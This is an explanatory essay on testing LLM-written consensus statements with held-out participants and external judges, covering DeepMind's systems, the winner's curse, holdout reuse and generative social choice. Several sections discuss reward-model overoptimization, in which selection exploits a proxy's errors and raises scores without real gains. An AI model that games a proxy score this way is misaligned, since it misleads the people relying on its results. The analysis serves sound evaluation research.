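# Held-out participants and external judges as tests of consensus statements

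## Why is a group's endorsement of its own consensus statement not enough?

A consensus statement is a short text meant to express a position that all members of a group can accept. Mediators, committees and citizens' assemblies have long written these statements by hand. Recently, researchers have also built systems in which a large language model reads the group members' opinions and drafts the statement. They usually judge the result by endorsement, meaning they ask each member how strongly they agree with the statement, typically on a seven-point scale.

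The systems that write these consensus statements choose wording that they predict the group will endorse, so a high rating from the group mostly confirms that the prediction was right. The statement may still be unfair to some of the group's members, or say nothing that a council could act on. Researchers therefore also collect ratings from people whose views played no part in producing the statement, and ask independent judges to assess its quality and fairness. The problems that each check can detect depend on how the statement was produced.

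### How two DeepMind systems write a statement

The two best-documented systems come from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Both run on Chinchilla, a 2022 language model several generations behind current ones, but later systems have kept much of their design.

For the earlier system, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) put UK residents into groups of four or five and gave them policy questions such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?"

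1. Every member privately writes an opinion, within five minutes.
2. A version of Chinchilla reads the question and the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements. The researchers had trained this version further on earlier statements that participants rated as high in quality.
3. A reward model, which is a second model trained to predict how much a given person will endorse a given statement, reads one member's opinion next to one candidate and puts out a score. For five members and 16 candidates that makes 80 scores.
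4. A welfare function combines the members' scores for each candidate into one number for the group.
5. The candidate with the highest number goes to the members, who rate it for agreement and, separately, for quality.

The reward model learned from people's ratings. Each participant in the training sessions rated six candidates, and the researchers turned these ratings into pairs and trained the model to predict which of two statements a person with that opinion would prefer. The welfare function has a single adjustable parameter, α, for how much inequality matters:

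$$W = \left(\frac{a_1^{1-\alpha} + a_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + a_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the predicted agreement scores of the group's $n$ members. At α = 0 the formula gives the plain average. As α grows, it puts more weight on the least satisfied member, until only that member counts. The choice of α did not reliably change how people rated the statements, and the main results use the average.

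The system did well on endorsement. Groups preferred its statements to those of Chinchilla with prompting alone more than 70% of the time. When a group had started out divided, 40.8% of rounds produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. Selecting among 16 drafts for predicted endorsement did raise endorsement, since agreement fell by a small but statistically significant amount when the researchers removed only that step. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge, however, that they "do not know exactly why the statements are preferred".

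Two years later, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It also generates 16 candidates and predicts each member's reaction, but it converts the predictions into a ranking for each person and holds a simulated election. The election uses the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting that compares candidates head to head. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the method changed because averaging scores assumes one person's strength of feeling can be compared directly with another's. Rankings avoid that assumption and give less advantage to someone who exaggerates.

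The machine repeats this procedure to produce several statements, which the members themselves rank. They then critique the winner. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements, the members rank those, and finally they choose between the top-ranked initial and revised versions. In the three main cohorts, they chose the revised one 64 to 68% of the time. In a separate contest against human mediators, whom the researchers had trained and offered a bonus for winning, members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

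A finished Habermas Machine statement has won a predicted vote and a real vote, then a second pair of votes after the group has said what it dislikes. This is a sensible way to find wording that the group's five members will accept, but it means the final endorsement figure comes from the same people whose preferences guided the search at every stage.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Choosing outcomes by their score favours whatever raises the score, including things unrelated to what the score was meant to measure.

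If a mediator writes a statement without thinking about ratings and the group gives it six out of seven, the rating is fairly good evidence that she found common ground. The same rating is weaker evidence when a system has generated 16 drafts and kept the one with the highest predicted rating, because part of the score may come from other things that lead people to rate a statement highly. We call this endorsement overfitting, which is a gain in endorsement from the people or the predictor a statement was optimised for, without a matching gain in what endorsement was meant to measure.

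Research on reward models gives reason to take the worry seriously. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that as a system optimises harder against a reward model, its score from that model keeps rising while its performance on the real objective peaks and then declines. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cautions that the "real objective" in the study was itself another reward model standing in for people. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the same thing happens when a system draws several outputs and keeps the best-scoring one, which is how both DeepMind systems work.

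*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak regime, in which optimising a measure further becomes useless, from a strong one, in which it makes the true outcome worse. The result in *Better Call Reward* (2026) looks like the weak kind. A language model trained for legal reasoning raised its score on a reward for surface features from −0.5 to 1.7, while its correctness score stayed near zero.

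Picking one draft out of 16 optimizes for the score far less than a long training run does, and neither DeepMind study reports that its statements got worse. The comparison with training therefore supports only a weaker claim, that a score can diverge from what it is meant to measure. For consensus statements this can happen in at least three ways, which need different remedies.

### Fitting the quirks of a few people

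Five people are a small sample of a town or a country. If one member of the speed-limit group is angry about delivery vans in her street, a draft that mentions the vans gains a point from her and loses none from the other four, so it beats an otherwise identical draft. But if nobody outside the group cares about the vans, mentioning them makes the statement fit this group better without improving it as a statement about speed limits.

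Passing moods and careless clicks have the same effect whenever members' own votes pick the winning statement. These ratings are noisy. Bakker and colleagues had participants rate every statement twice, and kept only 69% of the people in their evaluation data because the others' two ratings differed too much.

A statement for these five people should reflect what they think, so a phrase tailored to them isn't necessarily a quirk. But it is hard to tell good tailoring from overfitting.

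### Exploiting the reward model's errors

A reward model makes mistakes, and a search for the highest score tends to find them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a generator can produce three outputs, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It produces each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. The reward model gives 60% of its weight to acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature, on which the outputs score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rarest and least acceptable output gets the highest reward.

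A single draft has a 2% chance of being that output. With 16 drafts, the chance that it appears at least once, and therefore wins, is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. With 100 drafts, it is about 87%. The chance rises only because there are more candidates, not because the reward model has become worse.

When real members rate the final text, as in both DeepMind studies, they reveal some of these errors by rating it lower than the model predicted. If nobody asks the members, this check is missing. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform of the same name where AI agents write opinions for their users, propose candidate statements and rank them, often while the user is away. The winning statement is the one most agreeable to the agents, but the users may not agree with it.

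### Using something that nearly everyone likes

Third, even without unusual participants or faulty predictions, endorsement can mislead because some features of a statement raise almost anyone's ratings, whatever position it takes. Length seems to be one. Tessler and colleagues found that it affected participants' rankings and ratings, though the machine's advantage over human mediators in endorsement remained after they controlled for it. Vagueness may well be another, and it does more harm because a vague text defeats the purpose of a consensus statement.

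The speed-limit question comes from a real round. One participant thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some 30 mph limits in built-up areas reduced and better enforced. Another wanted lower limits to cut pollution and deaths. A third was mostly content and liked the reduced limits near schools. The machine's statement was that current limits are appropriate, and that there should be stricter enforcement near pedestrians and more education about fast driving. It takes a position on the limits, but doesn't specify who should act on enforcement and education, or by when.

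Now take two invented statements for a group of five on the same question.

- Specific: "The council should cut the limit from 30 to 20 mph on every street within 400 metres of a school by next September, and install cameras there."
- Vague: "Speed limits should keep everyone safe, suit local conditions and be fair to drivers."

Specificity is how much a statement commits to, and one can measure it by the positions or actions it rules out. The first statement rules out leaving the school streets as they are, waiting two years, or relying on signs alone. A council could raise limits or lower them and claim the second statement's support either way. Suppose the members would rate the two like this:

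| Member's view | Specific | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Wants lower limits everywhere | 7 | 5 |
| Wants lower limits near schools | 7 | 5 |
| Leans towards lower limits | 6 | 5 |
| Thinks the limits are fine | 2 | 6 |
| Drives for a living | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Lowest | 2 | 5 |

The vague statement scores higher on average, and its lead is much larger if only the least satisfied member counts. A welfare function meant to protect dissenters can therefore favor vague statements.

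A ranked election would elect the specific text here instead, since three of the five prefer it, but it can still elect a vague statement when there are more options. For example, two members might rank "20 mph on all residential streets" first, two "keep 30 mph" and one "20 mph near schools only", while all five rank the vague statement second. The vague statement then beats each of the first two proposals head to head by three votes to two, and the schools proposal by four to one. The Schulze method always elects a candidate that beats every other one, so it would elect the vague statement even though nobody ranked it first.

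Everyone in this example answered honestly. Participants in the Habermas Machine study rated their endorsement by answering "do you personally agree with this statement?", and a person can truthfully agree that speed limits should keep everyone safe. Sometimes a group agrees on nothing more specific, and then a vague statement is accurate. The mistake is to choose a vague statement over a more specific one that the group would also have accepted, or to present the high rating as support for a policy.

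Tessler and colleagues at DeepMind warned in 2026 that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance", though they note that the small-group statements were informative. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement over ten deliberations on Habermolt. They report that staying close to every agent makes the text more generic, while naming an actor, a mechanism or a deadline loses some support.

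Their numbers are less clear than that summary suggests. Two language models acted as judges, and both found the statement from a "be specific" prompt the most usable for a policymaker. But they disagreed sharply about how well it represented the agents. One judge preferred it to a plain one-shot statement in 26% of comparisons, and the other in 87%. The trade-off is plausible, but these results are weak evidence of how large it is, and the comparison used no human raters.

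### Who else could rate the statement

The obvious response is to ask people whose opinions were not used to produce the statement. The source opinions are the written views from which a system generated a statement. An included participant is a person whose opinion the system used to write or select the statement, and a held-out participant is someone whose opinion it did not use. Held-out participants are either excluded or fresh. An excluded participant belongs to the same group and wrote an opinion, but the researchers silently left it out. A fresh participant is newly drawn from the target population and had no part in producing the statement. An external judge is a third party who assesses the statement's quality or fairness without saying whether they agree with it.

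| Rater | Stake in the issue | Information | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included participant | Own views are at issue, and has put work into the process | Own opinion and the statement | Do you agree? |
| Excluded participant | The same, and does not know of the omission | Own opinion and the statement | Do you agree? |
| Fresh participant | Lives with the policy, but has put no work into the process | The statement, and whatever else the researchers show | Do you agree? |
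| External judge | Ideally none | The statement and, for fairness, the source opinions | Is it clear, informative, fair? |

Bakker and colleagues used excluded participants to test whether their statements depended on which opinions were supplied. Tessler and colleagues had third-party raters compare the machine's statements with those of human mediators.

In the Habermas Machine's usual procedure, members write privately and do not read each other's opinions. A member can therefore tell whether the statement includes her own view, but not whether it leaves out another member's. A judge who reads all five opinions can see the omission, but can't tell how much it would bother the member whose view was dropped. Finding that out requires asking people who care about the issue.

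Held-out participants can help expose the phrase about delivery vans, because one woman gave it a point and a stranger has no reason to do the same. They are much less likely to expose the vague statement about safety and fairness to drivers, since they would find as little to object to in it as the group did. An external judge may not help either. If asked whether the statement treats all sides fairly, the judge can in good faith give it full marks, because a text that commits to nothing is not unfair to anyone.

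## What can a held-out rating measure, in statistical terms?

To test whether a consensus statement pleases only the group that produced it, researchers can withhold from the system a person's opinion, some of a person's ratings, the person altogether, or the question. Each choice guards against a different leak, which is a way for information about the test to influence the statement.

| What researchers withhold | Leak it guards against | What it leaves open |
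|---|---|---|
| A member's opinion | Wording tailored to what she wrote | Her goodwill towards a process she took part in |
| Some ratings | Reporting the same ratings that picked the winner | Wording tailored to the members' lasting tastes |
| The whole person | Anything the system learned from or about the raters | Features that nearly everyone likes |
| The question | Phrases the system learned to use on this topic | Wording tailored to whoever wrote the new opinions |

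An omitted opinion has to be kept out of both drafting and selection. If the writing model never sees a member's opinion but the reward model still scores the drafts for her, the system will favour drafts that suit her.

Bakker and colleagues silently omitted up to two opinions at a time and recruited new people for every session. They also sorted 2,922 questions into 110 topics and kept whole topics, containing 302 questions, out of training. Participants preferred their favourite machine statement to their favourite opinion from another member 65% of the time on familiar topics and 59.5% of the time on unseen topics, with overlapping confidence intervals. The system kept most of its advantage, but the raters had supplied the opinions used to write the statements, so this comparison can't show whether the wording suited only them.

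In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) tested how well the language model GPT-4o could predict withheld ratings. Each of 100 people had rated five example statements about abortion policy on a seven-level scale. The researchers hid one rating and asked the model to predict it from the other four and the person's written answers. Its average error was 0.93 levels. The model had no part in choosing these statements, and its error may well be larger on a statement that won because the model scored it highly.

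### What a high rating consists of

One can write the group's average endorsement of the chosen statement as a sum:

$$R_{\text{group}} = V + L + F$$

V is substantive support, meaning how far people in the wider population accept the statement's position. L is the extra endorsement for features that nearly everyone likes, such as length, smooth prose or perhaps vagueness. F is fit, the extra endorsement for suiting these particular raters. If the reported figure is a predicted rating, F also includes the predictor's errors.

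A fresh sample from the same population supports the position to the same degree and likes the same general features, but there is no reason to expect it to share the five members' quirks. Its average rating is therefore V + L, apart from sampling error, so the holdout gap (the group's average minus the fresh sample's) estimates F alone.

Two invented statements show the consequence.

| | V | L | F | Group's rating | Fresh rating | Gap |
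|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| Statement B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 0.1 |

Statement B has less real support than A, yet it gets the higher fresh rating and almost no gap. Researchers see only the last three columns, so they can conclude that A's rating depended more on who was in the group, but not that B is the better statement.

The gap isolates fit only if the two sets of raters differ in nothing else. If the group came from a city and the fresh sample from the countryside, the gap will include the difference between city and country opinion. Members may also rate the statement half a point higher because they took part, and this goodwill would be mistaken for fit. Using excluded participants as the held-out raters reduces this problem, since they took part too and may show the same goodwill.

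### How much picking the best of 16 can add

Suppose a system writes 16 equally good drafts, meaning that the whole population would give each the same average rating. Five people rate all 16, and the draft with the highest average wins. A person's rating of a draft can differ from the population's average because, for example, she dislikes a phrase or clicks carelessly. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, after subtracting her tendency to rate everything high or low. Averaging over five people reduces the standard deviation to 1.5/√5, or about 0.67 points.

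The winner has the highest of 16 such averages. If the averages follow a normal distribution, the highest of 16 lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in expectation, compared with 1.03 for the highest of four. The winner's observed rating therefore exceeds its true average by

$$1.77 \times \frac{1.5}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 1.2 \text{ points.}$$

With 100 raters the excess falls to 1.77 × 1.5/10, or about 0.27. Selection achieved nothing in either case, because the drafts were equally good. Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect for decisions in general in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated.

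The calculation assumes that the raters are a random sample, that their reactions to different drafts are independent, and that the ratings used to choose the winner are also the ones reported. Real drafts often break the independence assumption because they share most of their wording. If a person's reactions to any two drafts have a correlation of 0.75, the part of the reactions that differs between drafts has half the standard deviation, and the excess falls from 1.2 to 0.6. A seven-point scale also limits the excess, because a draft with a true average of 6.5 can't gain a full point. Using more drafts increases the excess. Tessler and colleagues mention 32 candidates as an example, which would raise it from 1.2 to about 1.4.

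The assumption of equal quality matters most. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, confirm that expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this. If the drafts' true averages have standard deviation s, and the error in each observed average has standard deviation e, then

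$$\text{excess} = 1.77 \times \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}, \qquad \text{real gain} = 1.77 \times \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

The real gain is how much better the winner is than an average draft.

| Spread of true quality (s) | Raters | Excess | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.66 | 1.47 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

Choosing among drafts can thus inflate the winner's rating by almost a point and still improve the statement by half a point. A holdout gap is a reason to discount the winner's score, but it is not an argument against choosing among drafts.

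*Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, distinguishes between two gaps, one between the chosen option's estimate and that option's true mean, and the other between the same estimate and the truly best option. Fresh raters who see only the winner can measure the first gap, which is how much the estimate overstated the winner. To learn whether the system discarded a better draft, they would also have to rate the 15 losers.

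### When the system selects on predicted ratings

The DeepMind systems choose among drafts by predicted reactions, then ask the members for their ratings. The members' careless clicks come too late to influence the choice, so they don't inflate the winner's rating. The excess that remains has two parts.

The better the reward model predicts the five members' tastes, the better the winner suits them, and the more their ratings will exceed those of outsiders. In the earlier example of 16 equal drafts, if the predicted and real group averages have a correlation of 0.5 across drafts, the members' real ratings will exceed the population's by about half of 1.2 points, or 0.6. With a correlation of zero, there would be no excess. A small holdout gap can therefore mean that the predictor is poor, rather than that the statement has broad support.

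To the extent that the reward model is wrong, the predicted rating is higher than the real one. Researchers can detect these errors from the members' own ratings, but not from outsiders' ratings alone.

Adding members reduces sampling error, but it doesn't reduce prediction errors that all members share. One model predicts everyone's ratings, so if it overrates a phrase for one member, it may overrate it for all of them. Suppose these shared errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across drafts. Then choosing the draft with the highest predicted rating from 16 equally good ones inflates that rating by 1.77 × 0.5, or about 0.9 points, even in a group so large that errors specific to individual members average out.

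Testing the predictor on separate data may not reveal the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate on average and passes a test on held-out data, yet the option it ranks highest has a predicted outcome of at least half the maximum and a true outcome of zero. The test misses this error because its data cover all the options evenly, while the optimiser picks the option where the model is most wrong. Collecting real ratings of the winning statement does reveal the problem.

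A better writing model doesn't necessarily help either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the gap between predicted and true scores was very similar for larger and smaller writing models. More preference data does help, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and fitted the curve a + b√(log M) to the largest true improvement they could deliver, where M is the number of comparisons. √(log M) grows by only about 40% over that 500-fold increase in data.

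### How many people a holdout needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a gap of 0.3 points between included and fresh participants. They use the conventional 5% significance level and want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding the gap if it exists. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 in both arms, the number of people per arm is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 1.5^2}{0.3^2} \approx 390.$$

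The number of people needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. A gap of 1.2 points needs about 25 people per arm, a gap of 0.5 needs about 140, and a gap of 0.1 needs about 3,500. The number also depends on the spread of the ratings, which may be larger here because people use the scale differently. With a standard deviation of 2, the 0.3-point gap needs about 700 people per arm.

The fresh arm is fairly easy to fill. Bakker and colleagues paid participants about £15 an hour, and their whole study of 3,211 people cost roughly £46,000, or £14 each. The included arm is harder to fill because each group has only five members. To reach 390 included people, researchers need 78 groups with 78 different statements, and somewhat more if ratings within a group are correlated. The result is the average gap for a method of writing statements.

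The test is nearly useless for a single group. Even with unlimited fresh raters, the average of five members has a standard error of 0.67, so the gap would have to be about 1.9 points for the test to detect it with 80% power. A council with one statement from one group can use a fresh sample to learn how the public rates the statement, but it can't tell from a gap of 0.8 points whether the system overfitted or the group happened to like the statement more than most people would.

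Researchers need fewer participants if each person rates one statement that used her opinion and one that didn't, as in Bakker and colleagues' study. Comparing her two ratings cancels out her general tendency to rate high or low. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.5 across participants, about 196 people are enough to detect a 0.3-point difference. But the raters are all participants whose opinions were left out of one statement, so researchers can't use this design to learn how outsiders would react.

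A null result from a small study can leave room for a good deal of overfitting. With 50 people per arm, the standard error of the gap is 0.3, so a study that finds no difference still has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to +0.6.

### Why a holdout wears out

A panel of outsiders is a fair test the first time designers use it. If they then change the prompt or the reward model after seeing the result, ask the same panel again, and keep whichever version it rates highest, the panel becomes a second training group.

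Suppose 100 outsiders rate 20 versions of a system's statement, all equally good, and their reactions to the versions are independent. The expected maximum of 20 standard normal values is 1.87, and the earlier arithmetic gives each mean rating a standard error of 0.15 points. The highest-rated version therefore looks better than it is by 1.87 × 0.15, or 0.28 points, on average. That is about as large as the gap that required 390 people per arm to detect.

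*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses pure noise to show how reusing a holdout set can inflate the score measured on it. The experiment generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. An imagined analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, and built a classifier from 500 of them. It scored over 63% on both sets. The analyst had never trained on the holdout in the usual sense, but had used it to choose which attributes to keep.

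Hu and Tang observed something similar in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept changes that scored better on a fixed set of test items. With 16 items, the first accepted change overstated its gain by an average of 9.1 percentage points, close to the 9.0 that their normal model implies. After 11 to 20 rounds on the same items, the inflation reached 13.6 points. With 256 items, it was only 1.7 points. A consensus study uses people instead of test questions, but the selection works in the same way. The normal model matched the results on average but missed by several points in individual settings.

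Dwork and colleagues propose a remedy called Thresholdout, which stands between the designers and the holdout:

1. The designers submit a version, together with its average score on the training data.
2. The algorithm compares this with the score on the holdout.
3. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the designers learn almost nothing about the holdout.
4. If they differ, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
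5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The number of versions a holdout can check grows exponentially with its size, provided that few of them overfit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of overfitting versions a holdout can handle grows only with the square of its size.

The formal guarantee is impractical for panels of people. With 20 versions, a tolerance of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, a 5% chance of failure and the smallest possible budget, Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about 4.5 million raters. They did not intend the theorem's constants for direct use, and their own experiment used 10,000 examples with looser settings, but even 10,000 is far more than a typical consensus study recruits.

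A simpler rule is to let designers reuse one panel freely and recruit new people for the final test. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 items never used for selection removed the average bias from a reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points. Recruiting new people for every session, as Bakker and colleagues did for diversity, also prevents the bias that comes from reusing a panel.

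### From a random sample to a whole population

The selection bias is easy to bound with only 16 drafts. But a language model could in principle write any statement, and the more statements it can choose from, the easier it is to find one that happens to please the sample. Fish and colleagues prove that a random sample can still be enough, whatever the size of the population.

Their system writes a slate of k statements and assigns an equal share of the n people to each. The aim is a property they call balanced justified representation. With 100 people and five statements, it means that no 20 people would all rate the same other statement at or above some level, say "excellently", while each rates their assigned statement below that level.

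The basic procedure looks for the statement that n/k people would all rate as highly as possible, assigns it to the n/k people who like it most, removes them, and repeats. If the writing model finds the best statement each time and the predictor makes no mistakes, the slate has the property. But the writing model has to read everybody's opinions at once, which is impossible for a country, so the sampling version gives it the opinions of a new random subset of people in each round. The predictor still scores everyone.

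This could fail if preferences had no structure. Suppose every small set of people had a statement that they loved and everyone else disliked. From any sample, the model could write a statement that appealed only to that sample and miss one that millions would support. Fish and colleagues show that in such a world, a model that reads at most an eighth of the population at a time may need exponentially many attempts.

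To exclude such cases, they use the VC dimension, a measure of complexity from learning theory named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A statement and a rating level together pick out a subset of a group of people, namely those who rate the statement at that level or higher. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest group in which every subset can be picked out this way.

For example, suppose opinions lie on a line from left to right, and people like statements better the closer they are. With two people, a statement can please only the left one, only the right one, both or neither. With three, no statement can please the two at the ends and displease the one in the middle, so d is 2. If opinions vary along three such dimensions, d is 4. Without any assumption about opinions, d is still finite when statements have a maximum length. Fish and colleagues' crude bound for English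 comes to about 20 per word, or 2,000 for a 100-word statement.

Their theorem states that the slate has balanced justified representation with probability at least 1 − δ if the subset in each round has size

$$t = O\!\left(k^4\left(d + \log\frac{k}{\delta}\right)\right).$$

The "O" hides a constant factor, and n does not appear. The proof uses the standard result that with (d + log(1/δ))/ε² people, again up to a constant, the share of the sample who rate a statement above a given level is within ε of the population's share. This holds for all statements and levels at once, so it holds for whichever statement the system picks. The VC dimension replaces the number of drafts from the earlier calculation. The k⁴ appears because the proof needs ε = 1/(4k²), and the log k appears because the result must hold in all k rounds.

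The theorem applies to populations of any size, but the sample it requires can be large. For five statements, d = 4 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 86,000 times the unspecified constant. If the population is less than twice the required sample, the procedure uses everyone. Fish and colleagues' pilot had 100 participants and used the version without sampling, so the fresh sample that rated its slate favourably did not test this theorem.

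The theorem also assumes perfect predictions and perfect drafting. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), calculates how much errors weaken the guarantee. If predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β, and a draft can fall short of the best possible one by δ (a different δ from the one above), no procedure can in general guarantee representation to within less than 2β + δ. With β = 1 and δ = 0.5 on the seven-level scale, a group large enough to deserve its own statement could be 2.5 levels worse off than necessary.

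Even with perfect models, the guarantee concerns representation, not content. The proof uses only the ratings people give to statements, so it would still hold if they rated statements for length or politeness. Fish and colleagues try to make the ratings reflect content by asking people how well a statement captures their viewpoint. They also count a person as represented by one statement, not by several together, because they expect the alternative to produce slates of "vague, inoffensive statements".

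That precaution depends on having several statements. When k is 1, as for a consensus statement, only the entire population is large enough to complain. The property then rules out a statement only if some other statement's lowest rating would be higher than the chosen statement's highest rating. Both of the invented speed-limit statements, the 20 mph zone near schools and the promise to keep everyone safe, pass this test when compared with each other. For k = 1, the basic procedure maximises the lowest rating, so it would choose the vague statement, as would a welfare function that counts only the least satisfied member.

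## Does lower support among excluded people show overfitting or responsiveness?

A system could give every group that asked about speed limits the same vague statement about safety and fairness, and it might get good ratings even though nothing the members wrote had affected the text. Bakker and colleagues worried that their own results could have a similar explanation, since people might like the statements whatever their group had said. To test this, they withheld some members' opinions from the system and asked those members to rate the statements anyway.

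### What happened when the system missed an opinion

The main evaluation had 530 participants in groups of five. Everyone wrote an opinion, but for some statements the system received only three or four of the five, and the members did not know this. The instructions told them that an algorithm would combine all the participants' opinions, and each member's own opinion stayed on the screen while she rated the statements.

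Members rated each statement for agreement and for quality. They were instructed to judge quality by whether the statement was clear and coherent and justified its position, regardless of whether they agreed with it.

For each statement that used three or four opinions, the researchers took the median rating of the included members and subtracted the median rating of the excluded ones. If three included members give 6, 6 and 5, and two excluded members give 5 and 4, the medians are 6 and 4.5, and the difference is 1.5. Averaged over all such statements, the differences were:

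| Rating | Included minus excluded | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.47 | 0.21 to 0.73 |
| Quality | 0.10 | −0.05 to 0.25 |

The agreement gap is about half the distance between "somewhat agree" and "agree", and it is significantly larger than the gap in perceived quality (t = 2.94, p = 0.0036). This direct comparison is needed because a clear effect on one measure and an unclear effect on the other would not be enough to show that exclusion lowers agreement more than it lowers perceived quality.

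Excluded members thought the statements were about as well written as included members did, but agreed with them less. Bakker and colleagues see this gap as a good sign. They conclude that the system bases its statements on the opinions it receives, "rather than producing generically preferred statements", which both groups would have agreed with equally.

They report that exclusion does not affect quality ratings, which is slightly too strong. The interval reaches 0.25, more than half the agreement gap, so the data are consistent with either no effect on quality or a modest one.

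### Who is the statement for?

Suppose five households share a private road and want to agree on a speed limit. In real use, the system would read all five opinions, and researchers would leave a household out only for the test. If the excluded household gives the statement a lower rating, this suggests that its opinion would have changed the text, which is how the five households should want the system to work.

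Suppose a council collects opinions from five residents and publishes the resulting statement as the view of a town of 50,000. The system has not received the opinions of the other 49,995 people, so nearly everyone is in the position of the excluded household. The excluded rating is then the better guide to the town's support for the statement, and the same 0.47-point gap is a failure to generalise, because it measures how much the five residents' ratings overstate that support.

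The statement's text and ratings could be identical whether the lower support reflects overfitting or responsiveness. The two cases differ only in the target population, meaning the people whose position the statement should express.

Even for the town, the size of the gap isn't enough to judge the statement. If included residents average 6.0 and excluded residents average 5.5, the statement has a lot of support beyond the group. With averages of 4.3 and 3.8, the gap is still 0.5, but people outside the group are, on balance, slightly against the statement. A council should therefore look at the excluded average first, then use the gap to decide how far to discount the group's own average.

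Researchers have designed these systems for both kinds of target. The Habermas Machine looks for wording that a particular group will endorse, but Tessler and colleagues also propose using it in citizens' assemblies, where they say participants should be representative of the target population. In *Generative Social Choice*, the slate of statements on abortion policy had to represent people beyond the 100 who supplied opinions. The researchers therefore asked a new sample to rate the slate, and low ratings from that sample would have counted against it.

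Recruiting representative participants does not by itself show whether people outside a group would endorse its statement. Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. Endorsement was about as high as among the participants from the crowdsourcing platform, which suggests that the method works for a broader range of people. But each group rated statements that the machine had written from that group's own opinions. Researchers could test support outside the group by exchanging statements between groups.

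### Why a gap near zero is also ambiguous

If the excluded household on the private road rates the statement as highly as its neighbours do, the reason may be that all five households want much the same thing, so four opinions were enough to work out the fifth. Another possible reason is that the statement says only that drivers should be sensible, in which case the fifth opinion could hardly have made a difference.

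In Bakker and colleagues' data, agreement among the members must be a common reason for a small gap in support between included and excluded members. In about half of the rounds, all the members started out on the same side of the question, so an excluded member would usually find her own position in the statement anyway. If the gap was zero in these rounds, an overall average of 0.47 implies a gap of about 0.9 in the divided ones. We can't tell from the average alone whether this happened, so a breakdown by how divided the groups were would be useful.

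Blandness could also plausibly explain a small gap in support between included and excluded members. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, observes that people with different views typically agree more easily on anodyne or abstract statements than on concrete ones. If an anodyne statement pleases both groups equally, the exclusion test will show a gap of zero.

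Some evidence suggests that vagueness does not simply raise everybody's rating. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) ranked collective statements by ambiguity and compared people's agreement with them. Highly ambiguous statements did not win over people who were initially opposed, and they made initial supporters less enthusiastic. If the same is true of consensus statements, vagueness could shrink the gap by lowering the included members' ratings while leaving the excluded members' ratings unchanged. This is another reason to report both averages as well as the difference between them.

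### How much does the experiment support?

A gap of 0.47 doesn't fully support the phrase "rather than producing generically preferred statements". If included members give an average rating of 5.5, for example, excluded members give about 5.0. About two-thirds of the included members' margin above the scale's neutral point of 4 then remains among people whose opinions the system never read. The gap can't be used to determine how much of that remainder is real support for a shared position and how much comes from length or pleasant wording, because both cancel out in the subtraction. The experiment is good evidence that the statements' appeal isn't entirely generic, but it doesn't show whether most of it is.

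Bakker and colleagues say they don't know exactly why people prefer the statements. They point out that the full system also received more "excellent quality" ratings than its rivals, so its statements may be more sensible or better written. They also suggest that people may use quality as a proxy for agreement, which could give confident or authoritative writers more influence over the consensus. The exclusion result shows that agreement doesn't follow quality alone, since agreement fell by 0.47 points while quality fell by 0.10, but it could still follow quality in part.

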